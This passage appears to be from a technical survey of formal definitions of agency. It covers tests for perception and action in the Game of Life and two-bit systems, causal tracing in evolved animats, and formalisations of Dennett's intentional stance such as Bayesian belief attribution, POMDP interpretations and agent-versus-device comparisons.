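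The judge also needs a way to change how the entity affects its surroundings. In the two-bit system, M's only effect is that E copies it. We could replace E′ = M with E′ = NOT M, but M would still update to M XOR E, so M is not an agent by this test, even though it acts by Biehl and Polani's test. The glider is harder to test because the same law governs the cells inside and outside it. We can't change the law to alter how the glider affects its surroundings without also changing the glider.

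The heater avoids this problem because it can be altered by rearranging matter, without changing the laws of physics. In a cellular automaton large enough to contain a heater, the altered heater would be a different arrangement of cell values, and the original and altered heaters would belong to two histories under the same law. Kenton and colleagues' test therefore makes most sense for entities whose surroundings contain mechanisms that can be altered in this way. Its results also depend on which variables the judge uses to describe them.

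### Tracing an action to its causes

One can trace the causes of a particular action and see how many of them lie inside the entity, rather than ask what would have happened in a different world. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) does this for simulated agents called animats. An animat's brain is deterministic, so the study is a good example of how to divide causes between inside and outside without any role for chance.

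Each brain has at most eight nodes, which are either on or off: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. The animat is three units wide and moves left or right along the bottom of a world 35 units wide and 16 high, whose left and right edges join. Blocks fall diagonally, one per trial, and the animat has to catch some sizes and avoid others. A sensor is on when part of the block is directly above it. An animat needs some memory to tell which way a block is moving.

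Juel and colleagues evolved animats under three conditions. In each, they ran 50 separate populations of 100 animats for 30,000 generations. The animats mutated randomly, and those that succeeded in more trials had more offspring.

| Condition | Sensors | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Runs that reached 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 of 50 |
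| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |

They then looked for the causes of each motor state among the sensors and hidden nodes one step earlier. Roughly, an earlier state is a cause of a later one if the later state raises the probability that the earlier one occurred, and the strength of the cause, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which that probability rises. If a motor copies a hidden node, seeing the motor on raises the probability that the node was on from 1/2 to 1, which gives a strength of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the motor is on only when two nodes are both on, seeing it off raises the probability that a particular one of them was off from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives a strength of about 0.415 bits.

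The same action can have different causes on different occasions. In one trial, an animat moved right at step 15 and again at step 32. The state of one sensor, which is connected to both motors, was among the causes of the second move but not the first. A wiring diagram would not show this difference, because the wiring was the same both times.

To measure how far an animat's actions come from within, Juel and colleagues used the hidden nodes' share of the total causal strength. For the one-sensor condition, they mainly used the 11 successful runs. The animats in those runs had a larger hidden share than the baseline animats, as expected if memory makes up for a missing sensor. Animats with the hard task had about the same hidden share as the baseline, but their actions had causes spread over more nodes. The researchers suggest this is because the right move in the hard task depends more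 on context.

The researchers also traced the causes of the causes, going back up to 15 steps or until only sensors remained. In both difficult conditions, the chains were longer and more varied than in the baseline, and both sensors and hidden nodes contributed more causal strength. But the hidden nodes' share of that strength was larger only in the one-sensor animats. The results fit the researchers' prediction that tasks requiring more memory produce longer chains of causes inside the agent. The one-sensor figures need more caution because they describe only the minority of runs that solved the task.

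It is less clear that a larger hidden share means more agency. Removing a sensor leaves an animat with less information about the world, yet its actions then count as more internally caused. A row of hidden nodes could also do nothing except pass a sensor's signal to a motor ten steps later. The direct cause of every movement would be a hidden node, so the hidden share would be 100%, although the sensor would determine everything the motor does. Tracing the chain back far enough reveals the sensor's role, but it assumes that the causes of a cause are also causes of the final action. Juel and colleagues point out that philosophers still dispute this assumption, and they leave the question open.

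Albantakis asks more generally whether memories of the environment should count toward autonomy, and the delayed signal is an extreme case. If we discount them, very little in a deterministic animat can count as coming from within, apart from its wiring and starting state, but if we count them, even a simple delay contributes. Juel and colleagues also decided in advance which nodes belonged to the animat. They acknowledge that under a stricter definition of an agent, they would have to find its borders as well as show that its actions originate inside them.

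## Finding what the entity perceives

The test for action holds the environment fixed and checks whether a different entity could have continued differently. To test for perception, Biehl and Polani instead hold the entity fixed and vary the environment. They count as perception any difference that the environment makes to the entity's next step. They don't distinguish between perceiving, experiencing and receiving sensory input, and the entity needs no sense organs.

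### Grouping the states of the environment

In the perception-action loop, suppose the agent's variable M currently has the value m. Two environment states e and e* give M the same perception if

p(m′|m, e) = p(m′|m, e*) for every possible next value m′.

This rule sorts the environment states into groups, and each group is one perception. For example, if M's next value is 1 with probability 0.9 in two environment states and 0.2 in a third, M has two perceptions. If the probability were the same in all three states, there would be only one group, and Biehl would say M perceives nothing at that step. Under a deterministic law, two environment states are in the same group exactly when they lead to the same next value of M.

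In the two-bit system, E determines whether M flips, so the two values of E have different effects whether M is 0 or 1. If all four states are possible, M has two perceptions for each of its values. If only the three cycle states are possible, M = 0 occurs only with E = 1, so M has one perception when it is 0 and two when it is 1. M's possible perceptions therefore depend on the ensemble as well as the law.

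Conditional entropy can measure this too. H(M′|M) is the uncertainty about M's next value when only its present value is known. Under the deterministic law, all of this uncertainty comes from the environment. It is 1 bit if all four states are equally likely, and 2/3 of a bit if only the three cycle states occur, with equal probability. H(M′|E), which measured action, has the same values in both cases.

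A system can also have only perception or only action. E perceives M's value but never acts, while each of Biehl's two constant bits acts but perceives nothing, because nothing outside affects it.

Biehl and Polani use a stricter rule for the loop as a whole, in which two environment states belong together only if they have the same effect for every value of M. A single cell in the Game of Life shows the difference. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) sorts the 256 possible states of its eight neighbours into three classes: 28 with two live neighbours, 56 with three and 172 with any other number. We need all three classes only when the grouping has to work for both live and dead cells. A dead cell has two perceptions, because it comes alive in 56 cases and stays dead in 200. A live cell also has two, because it survives in 84 cases and dies in 172.

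The stricter grouping captures every influence that M receives from the environment. Biehl and Polani show that if a sensor between E and M passed on only the environment state's group, the probability of every history would stay the same.

### The surroundings of a glider

One can place a glider in every possible setting and see what happens, even though a glider isn't a fixed variable. Beer did this in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*. A ring of 24 cells immediately surrounds the glider and its layer of dead cells, and it can be filled in 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, ways. Beer tried all of them on one wedge and one rocket, the glider's two shapes, with the rest of the grid empty. He then used symmetry to get the results for the other 14 arrangements of the glider.

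Nearly all of these surroundings destroy the glider at the next step. A wedge survives 72,440 of them and a rocket survives 22,496, less than half a percent in each case. The surroundings a glider can survive fall into six classes, according to what the glider becomes.

| Shape now | Next step | Surroundings with this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | becomes a rocket, as on an empty grid | 8,320 |
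| Wedge | becomes a rocket going back the way it came | 8,192 |
| Wedge | becomes the mirror image of that returning rocket | 34,816 |
| Wedge | stays a wedge and keeps its direction | 21,112 |
| Rocket | becomes a wedge, as on an empty grid | 15,456 |
| Rocket | stays a rocket but turns through a right angle | 7,040 |

Each total follows from the rule of the Game of Life. For example, 8,192 surroundings turn a wedge into a returning rocket. One of the cells that must stay dead has three live neighbours inside the glider, so it will come alive unless a particular cell in the ring is also alive. By similar reasoning, six other ring cells must be dead, and another six can form only four patterns. The remaining eleven can each be alive or dead, which gives 4 × 2¹¹ = 8,192 possibilities.

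Beer describes the six classes as the glider's Umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular organism experiences it. We can tell nearly 17 million surroundings apart, but a glider responds only to differences between these classes. The classes don't match categories we would use for an animal's surroundings, such as food or predators. Beer concludes that they result from how a glider maintains itself, and are not objective features of the grid that exist before there is a glider.

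How the surroundings affect the glider also depends on its present shape. Any surroundings that make a wedge stay a wedge would destroy a rocket. Only 1,148 of the 16.8 million possible surroundings destroy neither shape.

A glider departs from its normal next step only if there are live cells in at least two separate places around it, and another glider can touch it in only one place. If two gliders meet on an otherwise empty grid and both survive, each therefore continues as if the other weren't there, so by this definition a neighbouring glider and empty space are the same perception.

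The six classes include changes of direction, which an outside observer can see. Beer argues that a glider cannot determine its own orientation, so from the inside it has only two states, wedge and rocket. Each state has two perceptions, one that preserves the shape and one that changes it. A single cell also has two perceptions in each of its states, so a glider seen from the inside makes no more distinctions at each step than one of its cells.

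Beer's totals depend on the rest of the grid being empty. When a glider moves, it takes over some cells of the ring around it, and the next values of those cells depend partly on a second ring further out. If everything beyond the first ring is empty, a glider survives in about one of 353 cases. When the second ring varies too, this falls to the one in 786 that Beer and colleagues counted. They note that a glider cannot sense the second ring, even though that ring affects whether the glider survives.

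### From variables to patterns

Beer could sort the surroundings because the glider's 16 arrangements were already known. A general method has no such list. It starts with an entity-set, chosen by some other criterion, and each entity in it is a pattern with only one next step. Biehl and Polani therefore look for alternatives among other entities. To find what an entity x perceives at step t, the judge does the following:

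1. Collect all entities that have exactly the same past as x, up to and including step t, and still exist at step t + 1. This includes x itself.
2. List the environments at step t that can occur together with at least one of these entities.
3. Sort the entities into branches, putting two in the same branch if they are identical at step t + 1.
4. Calculate the probability of each branch in each environment, given that one of the entities occurs.
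5. Group environments that give every branch the same probability. Each group is a perception.

In symbols, the probability of a branch b in an environment e is

P(b|e) = Σ p(y|e, past), over the entities y in b, divided by the same sum over all the entities from step 1.

The division is necessary because it might be that none of the entities occurs, for example if the environment destroys the glider.

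Biehl and Polani prove that if the entities are the complete histories of a variable M, P(b|e) equals p(m′|m, e). The branches take the place of M's possible next values. If the law is deterministic and entities don't overlap, each environment on the list gives one branch probability 1. The judge then groups environments by what the entity becomes, as Beer did. A wedge has four perceptions and a rocket has two. Biehl presents the definition as generalising Beer's classes to any entity-set and to laws that involve chance.

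The definition covers only one step ahead. Biehl notes that looking further ahead can split the groups but never merge them. In the Game of Life, influence travels at most one cell per step, so looking further ahead also means including more distant surroundings.

Although perception concerns only the next step, the environments in the list must be compatible with an entity's entire future. In Beer's figures, a wedge survives one step in 72,440 surroundings, but if the grid then evolves on its own, only 4,458 of these leave a glider after two steps, and only 2,241 leave one after more than ten. A judge who counts only gliders that last more than ten steps as entities would therefore have far fewer environments to sort at the first step. Biehl admits that this looks strange from a causal perspective, and suggests thinking of the listed environments as those that some entity will go on to distinguish.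 The perception-action loop makes the same assumption, but nobody notices because M always has a next value.

Dividing by the probability that one of the entities occurs also hides how likely an environment is to destroy the entity. Under a probabilistic law, one environment might destroy an entity 99 times in 100 and another might never destroy it. Both count as the same perception if the branches have the same relative probabilities when the entity survives. Beer's study includes a state for the absence of a glider, and a judge could similarly treat destruction as an additional branch, but Biehl does not.

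### A noisy example and the problem of overlap

Biehl works out the probabilities for the noisy version of the two constant bits, where the chance of no change at each step is 0.97 and the chance of each possible jump is 0.01. Two of the entities in this system are:

- x, in which the bottom bit is 1 at steps 1 and 3, and the top bit is 0 at steps 2 and 3
- y, which is the same except that the top bit is 1 at steps 2 and 3

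Neither entity specifies the bottom bit at step 2. They are identical at step 1, when their environment is the top bit.

Suppose the top bit starts at 0. There are two ways for x to occur. Either nothing changes, with probability 0.97² = 0.9409, or the bottom bit flips and then flips back, with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. The total is 0.9410. For y to occur, the top bit has to flip, which gives a total of 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.01² = 0.0098. Dividing each total by their sum gives

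P(x) = 4705/4754 and P(y) = 49/4754,

or about 99% and 1%. If the top bit starts at 1, the two probabilities are reversed. The two environments are therefore two different perceptions.

This is an unusual kind of perception, because both entities perceive the present value of the top bit, which they will include at the next step.

The calculation works because x and y never occur together. But another entity, z, is the same as y except that the bottom bit must also be 1 at step 2. It has the same past as y but differs at step 2, so it belongs in a different branch. Whenever z occurs, y occurs too, and they occur together with probability 4753/20000, or about 24%. If the judge includes both branches, their probabilities no longer describe alternatives of which exactly one happens.

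Biehl can avoid this by considering only entities that exclude one another, but then has to choose between y and z. With x and z, the probabilities are 9410/9507 and 97/9507 when the top bit starts at 0. This changes the probability of x only from 98.97% to 98.98%, and both choices distinguish the same two environments. But the definition gives no reason to prefer either choice, and in other systems the choice could change which environments belong together.

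Forbidding overlap would make the perceptions unique. Under a broad version of this rule, two entities that share a cell at some step never occur in the same history. This makes sense for solid objects, which can't be in the same place at the same time, but it also means that an animal and one of its biological cells can't both be entities. Biehl mentions that the biological cells might fail some other criterion for entities, or that there might be different levels of organisation, but does not settle the matter.

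A narrower rule is enough for perception. Two entities with the same past that later differ must never occur in the same history. An animal and one of its liver cells can both occur because their pasts differ. But a dividing bacterium can break the rule. If a judge counts the mother cell and one daughter as one entity, and the mother cell and the other daughter as another, then two entities with the same past both occur. The judge could instead say that the mother cell ends when it divides, or treat the mother and both daughters as a single entity that splits in two, which is how Biehl describes cell division.

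The entities that Biehl's criterion selects violate even the narrower rule, as y and z show. Taking each history's entities from a single partition would prevent overlap, but in the noisy system this can leave the whole history as the only entity, with no environment to perceive. So only some sets of entities give unique perceptions.

### Whether influence is enough

Under this definition, a stone perceives the sun when the sun warms it. Biehl can accept this because perception is only one of the conditions for being an agent. The word "perception" may still suggest too much. Beer makes a similar point about "cognitive domain", Maturana and Varela's term for all the interactions a system can take part in without losing its identity. Beer calls this use of "cognitive" controversial and suggests the more neutral "domain of interactions".

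One could require the system's own state to contribute to the response. When a Game of Life cell has exactly two live neighbours, as it does in 28 of the 256 possible arrangements of neighbours, its next value depends on its present one. In the other 228, the neighbours alone determine it. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* treats a system's influence on its own next state as necessary but not sufficient for agency, and as non-mental. This requirement would exclude E in the two-bit system, because M overwrites E at every step and E's present value contributes nothing to its next one. It would not exclude the stone, because the stone's next temperature depends partly on its present one.

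Beer discusses a different objection from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who argues that a system that merely maintains itself distinguishes only between survival and destruction, whereas an organism also distinguishes better situations from worse ones. Beer replies that the shape a glider takes affects what it can survive next. A wedge can survive more than three times as many surroundings as a rocket, so perceptions that lead to different shapes implicitly have different values for the glider. This shows that some perceptions are better for a glider than others, but not that the glider does anything to bring about the better ones.

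The definition also does not allow for misperception. If a fish bites a lure exactly as it would bite a worm, the lure and the worm are the same perception under the definition, and nothing in it makes the bite a mistake. To say that the fish mistook the lure for a worm, we would have to know what it was trying to get or what it believed was there.

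## Attributing goals and beliefs

A judge needs a way to attribute goals and beliefs to the fish in order to say that it mistook the lure for a worm. Biehl does not provide one, and most researchers who have tried to do so start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Dennett asks when it helps to describe something as having beliefs and desires. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its parts and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system is rational, works out what it would believe and want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Both stances can apply to the same deterministic system, because they are two ways of predicting the same behaviour.

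In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance is more useful for a game-playing computer. The neural network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo can play well just by reacting to the position, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

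### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask whether an attribution of beliefs is consistent, not whether it is useful. They start with a machine that has internal states and receives an input at each step. An interpretation of the machine adds three things:

- a set of hidden states h that the outside world might be in
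- a model κ(h′, s|h), the probability that the world moves from h to h′ and sends the input s
- an interpretation map ψ(h|y), which assigns to each internal state y a probability distribution over the hidden states, its "belief"

The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Whenever the machine can go from y to y′ on receiving s,

ψ(h′|y′) = Σ κ(h′, s|h) ψ(h|y) / Σ κ(h″, s|h) ψ(h|y),

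where the upper sum runs over h and the lower one over h and h″. If the belief gives s a probability of zero, the lower sum is zero and any new belief is allowed.

One example is a machine that receives "heads" or "tails" and stores only n, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose somebody is tossing one of two coins, and the hidden state is which one. Coin A lands heads two times in three and coin B one time in three. We can interpret state n as the belief that the coin is A with probability 2ⁿ/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is 1/2 at n = 0, 2/3 at n = 1 and 4/5 at n = 2. These beliefs follow Bayes' rule, under which each head doubles the odds of A and each tail halves them, because the odds in state n are 2ⁿ to 1 and each toss raises or lowers n by one.

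The real inputs need not come from a coin. If heads and tails alternate, the counter moves back and forth between 0 and 1, and its belief moves between 1/2 and 2/3. Its beliefs never reflect the pattern, so they are consistent but wrong. The approach therefore allows for the fish's mistake, which the definition of perception did not. It also differs from the free energy principle, which derives the beliefs from the dynamics of the actual environment.

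The drawback is that a machine can have many consistent interpretations. If one coin lands heads 3/4 of the time and the other 1/4 of the time, the formula 3ⁿ/(1 + 3ⁿ) works equally well. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation with only one possible hidden state, so there is nothing to learn about it.

Randomness in the machine makes beliefs harder to attribute. If an input can lead to several next states, Bayes' rule still gives only one new belief, so all of those states must share it. In the two-bit system, M flips when its input E is 1. Without noise, M can stand for a hidden bit that flips whenever the input is 1. But if M also flips at random once in a million steps, either value can follow any input, so both must stand for the same belief. Losing every belief to such rare errors seems too harsh. It happens because the definition requires exact Bayesian updating, and Virgo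 and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate updating.

### Adding a goal

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. It has hidden states, actions that influence them, inputs that give partial information about them, and a reward r(h, a) for taking action a in hidden state h. To solve it is to choose actions that maximise the expected value of

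Σ γᵗ⁻¹ r(hₜ, aₜ),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best action depends only on the current belief, so we can write the solution as a function π* from beliefs to actions.

A system with output ω(m) in state m then counts as solving the POMDP if its beliefs are consistent and

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)) for every state m.

The system always does what would be best if the beliefs attributed to it were true. Biehl and Virgo propose to use "agent" for the system together with the POMDP, so the system alone is not an agent by this definition.

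We can turn the coin counter into an example by making it name a coin at each step. Suppose it outputs "A" when n is at least 3 and "B" otherwise. At least two interpretations fit:

- The counter starts with no opinion about the coin but is cautious. Naming A earns 1 if correct and costs 5 if wrong, while naming B earns nothing. Naming A is then worth −1/5 on average at n = 2 and 1/3 at n = 3.
- The counter earns 1 for naming either coin correctly but is sceptical about A, with starting odds of 6 to 1 against it. The odds of A are 4 to 6 at n = 2 and 8 to 6 at n = 3.

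The counter's workings give no reason to interpret it as cautious rather than sceptical. The rewards and hidden states are only part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives the rewards.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider a deterministic system made up of an agent and its real environment, and let an observer choose a "good set" of their joint states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as inputs arrive. These beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities. A related paper, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), had linked belief maps to control theory, but only for controllers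 that can observe everything they control.

Suppose the observer decides it is good for the two-bit system to keep moving. Once on its three-state cycle, the system never leaves it, so M is a good regulator and R is the cycle. On the cycle, E is always 1 when M is 0, and E can be 0 or 1 when M is 1. So M = 0 can stand for the belief that E is 1, and M = 1 for having no idea what E is.

E is also a good regulator by the same reasoning, and E = 0 can be interpreted as the belief that M is 1. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry. The observer chooses which side to treat as the agent and what goal to attribute to it, but the law determines whether a set like R exists.

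### Updating as if success had not come

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, leave internal states out and look only at behaviour. They prove their results in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). A policy here gives the probability of each output after every possible sequence of inputs and outputs. It interacts with an environment that takes the outputs, sends back inputs and, at each step, also signals either "success" or "nothing". The system never receives this signal. Its goal is to make success happen at least once, so the score of a policy π in an environment ε is

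S(π, ε) = Σ P(the first success comes at step n), summed over all n.

A system's policy is optimal for an environment ε if no other policy scores higher in ε. We can then treat the system as if it believed it was in ε and wanted to succeed, regardless of which environment it is actually in.

These attributed beliefs have to be updated in an unusual way. Suppose an agent's goal is to succeed at least once in two steps. The first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to situation X; otherwise it leads to situation Y. The agent cannot tell X from Y, and succeeding at the second step requires action A in X and action B in Y. The agent should choose B, even though Bayes' rule gives X a probability of 0.9, because in X it has already succeeded, so its choice matters only in Y. If the right action always works, B makes at least one success certain, whereas A leaves the probability at 0.9.

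McGregor and colleagues prove in general that an optimal policy remains optimal as time passes if we update the attributed environment on the inputs and outputs so far and on the assumption that success has not yet come, even if it has. The proof is by contradiction. If another continuation scored higher in the updated environment, a policy that followed the original up to that point and then switched to the better continuation would beat the original, which was assumed to be optimal.

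One can also keep ordinary Bayesian updating by choosing an environment that never signals success twice. In the example, no further success would then be possible under X, so a 90% belief in X would no longer favour A.

### Every deterministic policy is uniquely best at something

It is easy to find an environment in which a given policy is optimal. In what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, no policy ever succeeds, so all policies score 0 and all are optimal, including a stone's.

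This interpretation doesn't help us predict what the system will do. A more informative interpretation would use an environment in which the policy is the only optimal one, because the attributed beliefs and goal would then fully determine the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists for every deterministic policy and for no other policies.

A policy that involves chance can't be the only optimal one. Suppose a policy goes left with probability 0.7 at some point, and two others go left with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 at that point but are otherwise the same. Tossing a fair coin in advance to choose between these two produces the same behaviour as the original policy. The original's score is therefore the average of their scores, so at least one of them scores as high or higher.

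For the other direction, take any deterministic policy π and build an environment to test for it:

1. At each step the environment sends a random input, so every sequence of inputs can occur.
2. As long as every earlier output was the one π would have given, it signals success with probability 3/4.
3. After the first output that differs from π, it turns into the doom environment.

The chance that π has had no success after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero, so π scores 1. Any other policy has some chance of deviating from π before its first success, after which it never succeeds. For example, suppose there are two possible inputs, and another policy differs from π only in its third output after one particular pair of inputs. That pair occurs with probability 1/4, and the first three steps pass without success with probability 1/64. The other policy fails with probability 1/256, so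 it scores less than π.

The 3/4 could be any number strictly between 0 and 1. If it were 1, success would come at the first step and nothing after that would matter, so many policies would be optimal.

### Why this helps determinism but not the judge

Using the testing environment, we can trivially interpret any deterministic system as believing that it will lose any chance of success unless it does exactly what it actually does. For example, we can treat the sunlight on a stone as its input and the stone's temperature, rounded to the nearest degree, as its output. If the stone follows a deterministic law from a known starting state, its policy is the only optimal one for an environment that requires exactly this pattern of warming and cooling.

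Determinism therefore doesn't prevent a system from having goals in this sense. McGregor and colleagues also prove that for any policy and environment, some deterministic policy scores at least as high, so an agent with unlimited memory doesn't need to act randomly to succeed.

The judge still needs more than one possible history, because many policies give the same outputs for any single sequence of inputs. McGregor and colleagues assume the theorist knows, or has a model of, what the system would do with other inputs.

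What the judge knows about the starting state also matters. If M is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, its first output is random, so no environment has M's policy as its only optimal one. Such an environment does exist if the judge knows M's starting value. Knowing more has the opposite effect in Biehl and Polani's test for action, where M no longer counts as acting once the judge knows the starting state of the whole system.

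The same theorems undermine attempts to recognise agents by their optimality. A bacterium and a stone are each uniquely optimal for something, so we need another reason to take the bacterium's goal more seriously. McGregor and colleagues call their result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". They suspect that the trivial interpretation will rarely, if ever, help to explain a real agent, but their framework can't rank it below any other. The framework also can't distinguish between beliefs that are true in the same circumstances, such as the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits and the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

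### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues return to Dennett's idea that some systems suit the intentional stance better than others, and turn it into a calculation. They describe a "device" directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. Before seeing any behaviour, they give the two kinds of description equal probability. Bayes' rule then gives

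P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each term on the right averages over many possible agents or devices.

This approach was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on what is directly in front of it and its last move. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves, which gives 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest path, with occasional mistakes.

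The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability under the two kinds of description. Lower scores are better, and a description that scores one point lower assigns the path about 2.7 times the probability.

| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
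| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (92%) |

These verdicts match what most people would say, and the third path shows that an agent can be quite inefficient and still count as one. But the verdicts depend heavily on which agents the judge considers. The score of 30.3 for the triangle that changes its target assumes that agents can switch goals. If every agent must keep one goal, the score is 92.1 and the triangle is judged to be a device. Similarly, "avoid walls" was not among the four goals, so no agent was likely to explain the wall-following path.

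The test also gives little information about what produced the behaviour. The experimenter can make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so a person could have chosen the path that counts as a device's.

For a more general version, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each description a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of length. This would deal with the trivial interpretation, because the goal "do exactly what this stone does" contains a full description of the stone's behaviour and so can't be much shorter than the description of the stone as a device.

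Judging by description length alone causes a different problem, however. One can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device by adding a general program for working out the best action. That program has a fixed length, so describing something as an agent can never shorten the description by more than that length. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising devices for computing time as well. But if agents incur no penalty for planning, everything may look like an agent, so the researchers suggest a heavier penalty on the length of goals. Whether something counts as an agent thus depends on how the person judging sets these penalties, which fits the researchers' view that the probability of agency is subjective.

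### Limits on memory

McGregor and colleagues suspect the solution lies in bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited resources. They call a policy optimal within a class if no other policy in that class scores higher. For example, the class might contain only policies with no memory.

In a version of a well-known puzzle, a driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to turn off at the second one but can't remember whether any exits have gone by. The driver can only choose a probability p of continuing at each exit. The chance of continuing once and then turning off is p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2. So the only optimal policy without memory is a random one. A driver with memory could continue once, turn off at the next exit and always succeed.

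The driver's attributed beliefs also fail to update properly. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the best policy in the updated environment is always to turn, but a driver without memory still turns only half the time. McGregor and colleagues prove that the updating works if every policy in the class can be changed in how it responds to one particular experience without changing the rest of its behaviour. A limit on memory can rule out such changes.

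However, limiting the class of policies does not remove the trivial interpretation. A deterministic policy that does better than all others in its testing environment also does better there than the other members of any smaller class that contains it. To exclude stones, the judge would also have to limit the environments, such as to those with a short description, which again requires choosing a measure of simplicity.

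### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a version of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a commitment made by whoever is judging whether a system is an agent, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

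- For the boundary, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- The source of an action depends on the variables in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues, who look for agents by changing what their actions do, say so themselves.
- Any system with outputs can have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees may have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock may have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, the judge needs a further principle.
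- Adaptation depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. Other results support the argument. Under Biehl and Polani's definition, whether a glider acts depends on whether the judge counts the dead cells around it, and a proof involving the testing environment supports the point about goals.

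Abel and colleagues' claim that the choices are arbitrary is less certain. Orseau and colleagues' method compares descriptions by how well they predict, and among the descriptions they allow, a triangle that heads straight for a balloon is easier to predict when described as an agent. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame. In their work on good regulators, Virgo and colleagues take a middle position, in which the observer supplies the goal but the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

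The comparison with physics also raises the standard for a theory of frames. An object's speed depends on the frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting it between frames and know which quantities are the same in all of them. Nobody has yet given such rules for agency.

### A hierarchy of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This is a consequence of Abel and colleagues' view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. A test that doesn't depend on a frame would be a stronger reply, and Kagan and colleagues propose something that might serve as one.

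They want to look at how a system works inside, because behaviour can mislead. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and would have won with better ones. They therefore sort systems by how they turn an input I into an output R. Leaving out random errors, the classes are:

| Class | Rule | Simulated example |
|---|---|---|
| I: reacts, without memory | R(t) = α(t) I(t) | thermostat |
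| II: has memory but a fixed rule | R(t) = T[I(t)] | memristor |
| III: changes its own rule | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ], Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | adaptive memristor |

A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the past voltages applied to it. The adaptive version also slowly adjusts its sensitivity and offset according to its recent activity. Kagan and colleagues hold that only systems in Class III can be agents, but that being in Class III is not enough to make a system an agent.

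In simulations, each system was given a regular wave as input, and its output was plotted against that input. The thermostat produced two straight lines, and the ordinary memristor produced a loop that retraced itself, which is a sign of memory. The adaptive memristor's loop drifted over time. In another test, the wave's frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, and sensitivity was estimated over successive windows of about four seconds. The ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled to a constant, while the adaptive one's rose markedly. Anyone who measures the same inputs and outputs should get the same curves.

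As with the thermostat that reverses its own switch, it is hard to decide what counts as a change of rule. If M's next value is its output, we can say that M always follows the rule M XOR E and has one bit of memory, which puts it in Class II. But we can also say that M switches between two rules, copying the input if its last output was 0 and inverting it if its last output was 1. Each output then determines the next rule, as in the equations for Class III.

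Kagan and colleagues could answer that they also require an irreversible change to the input, and that copying and inverting are both reversible. But their adaptive memristor can be redescribed in the opposite direction. Its sensitivity and offset change according to fixed equations, so one could count them as two more parts of its memory and place the device in Class II. The drifting curves show that some of the device's variables change slowly, but not whether those variables belong to its state or to its rule.

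## Building agents inside simple deterministic worlds

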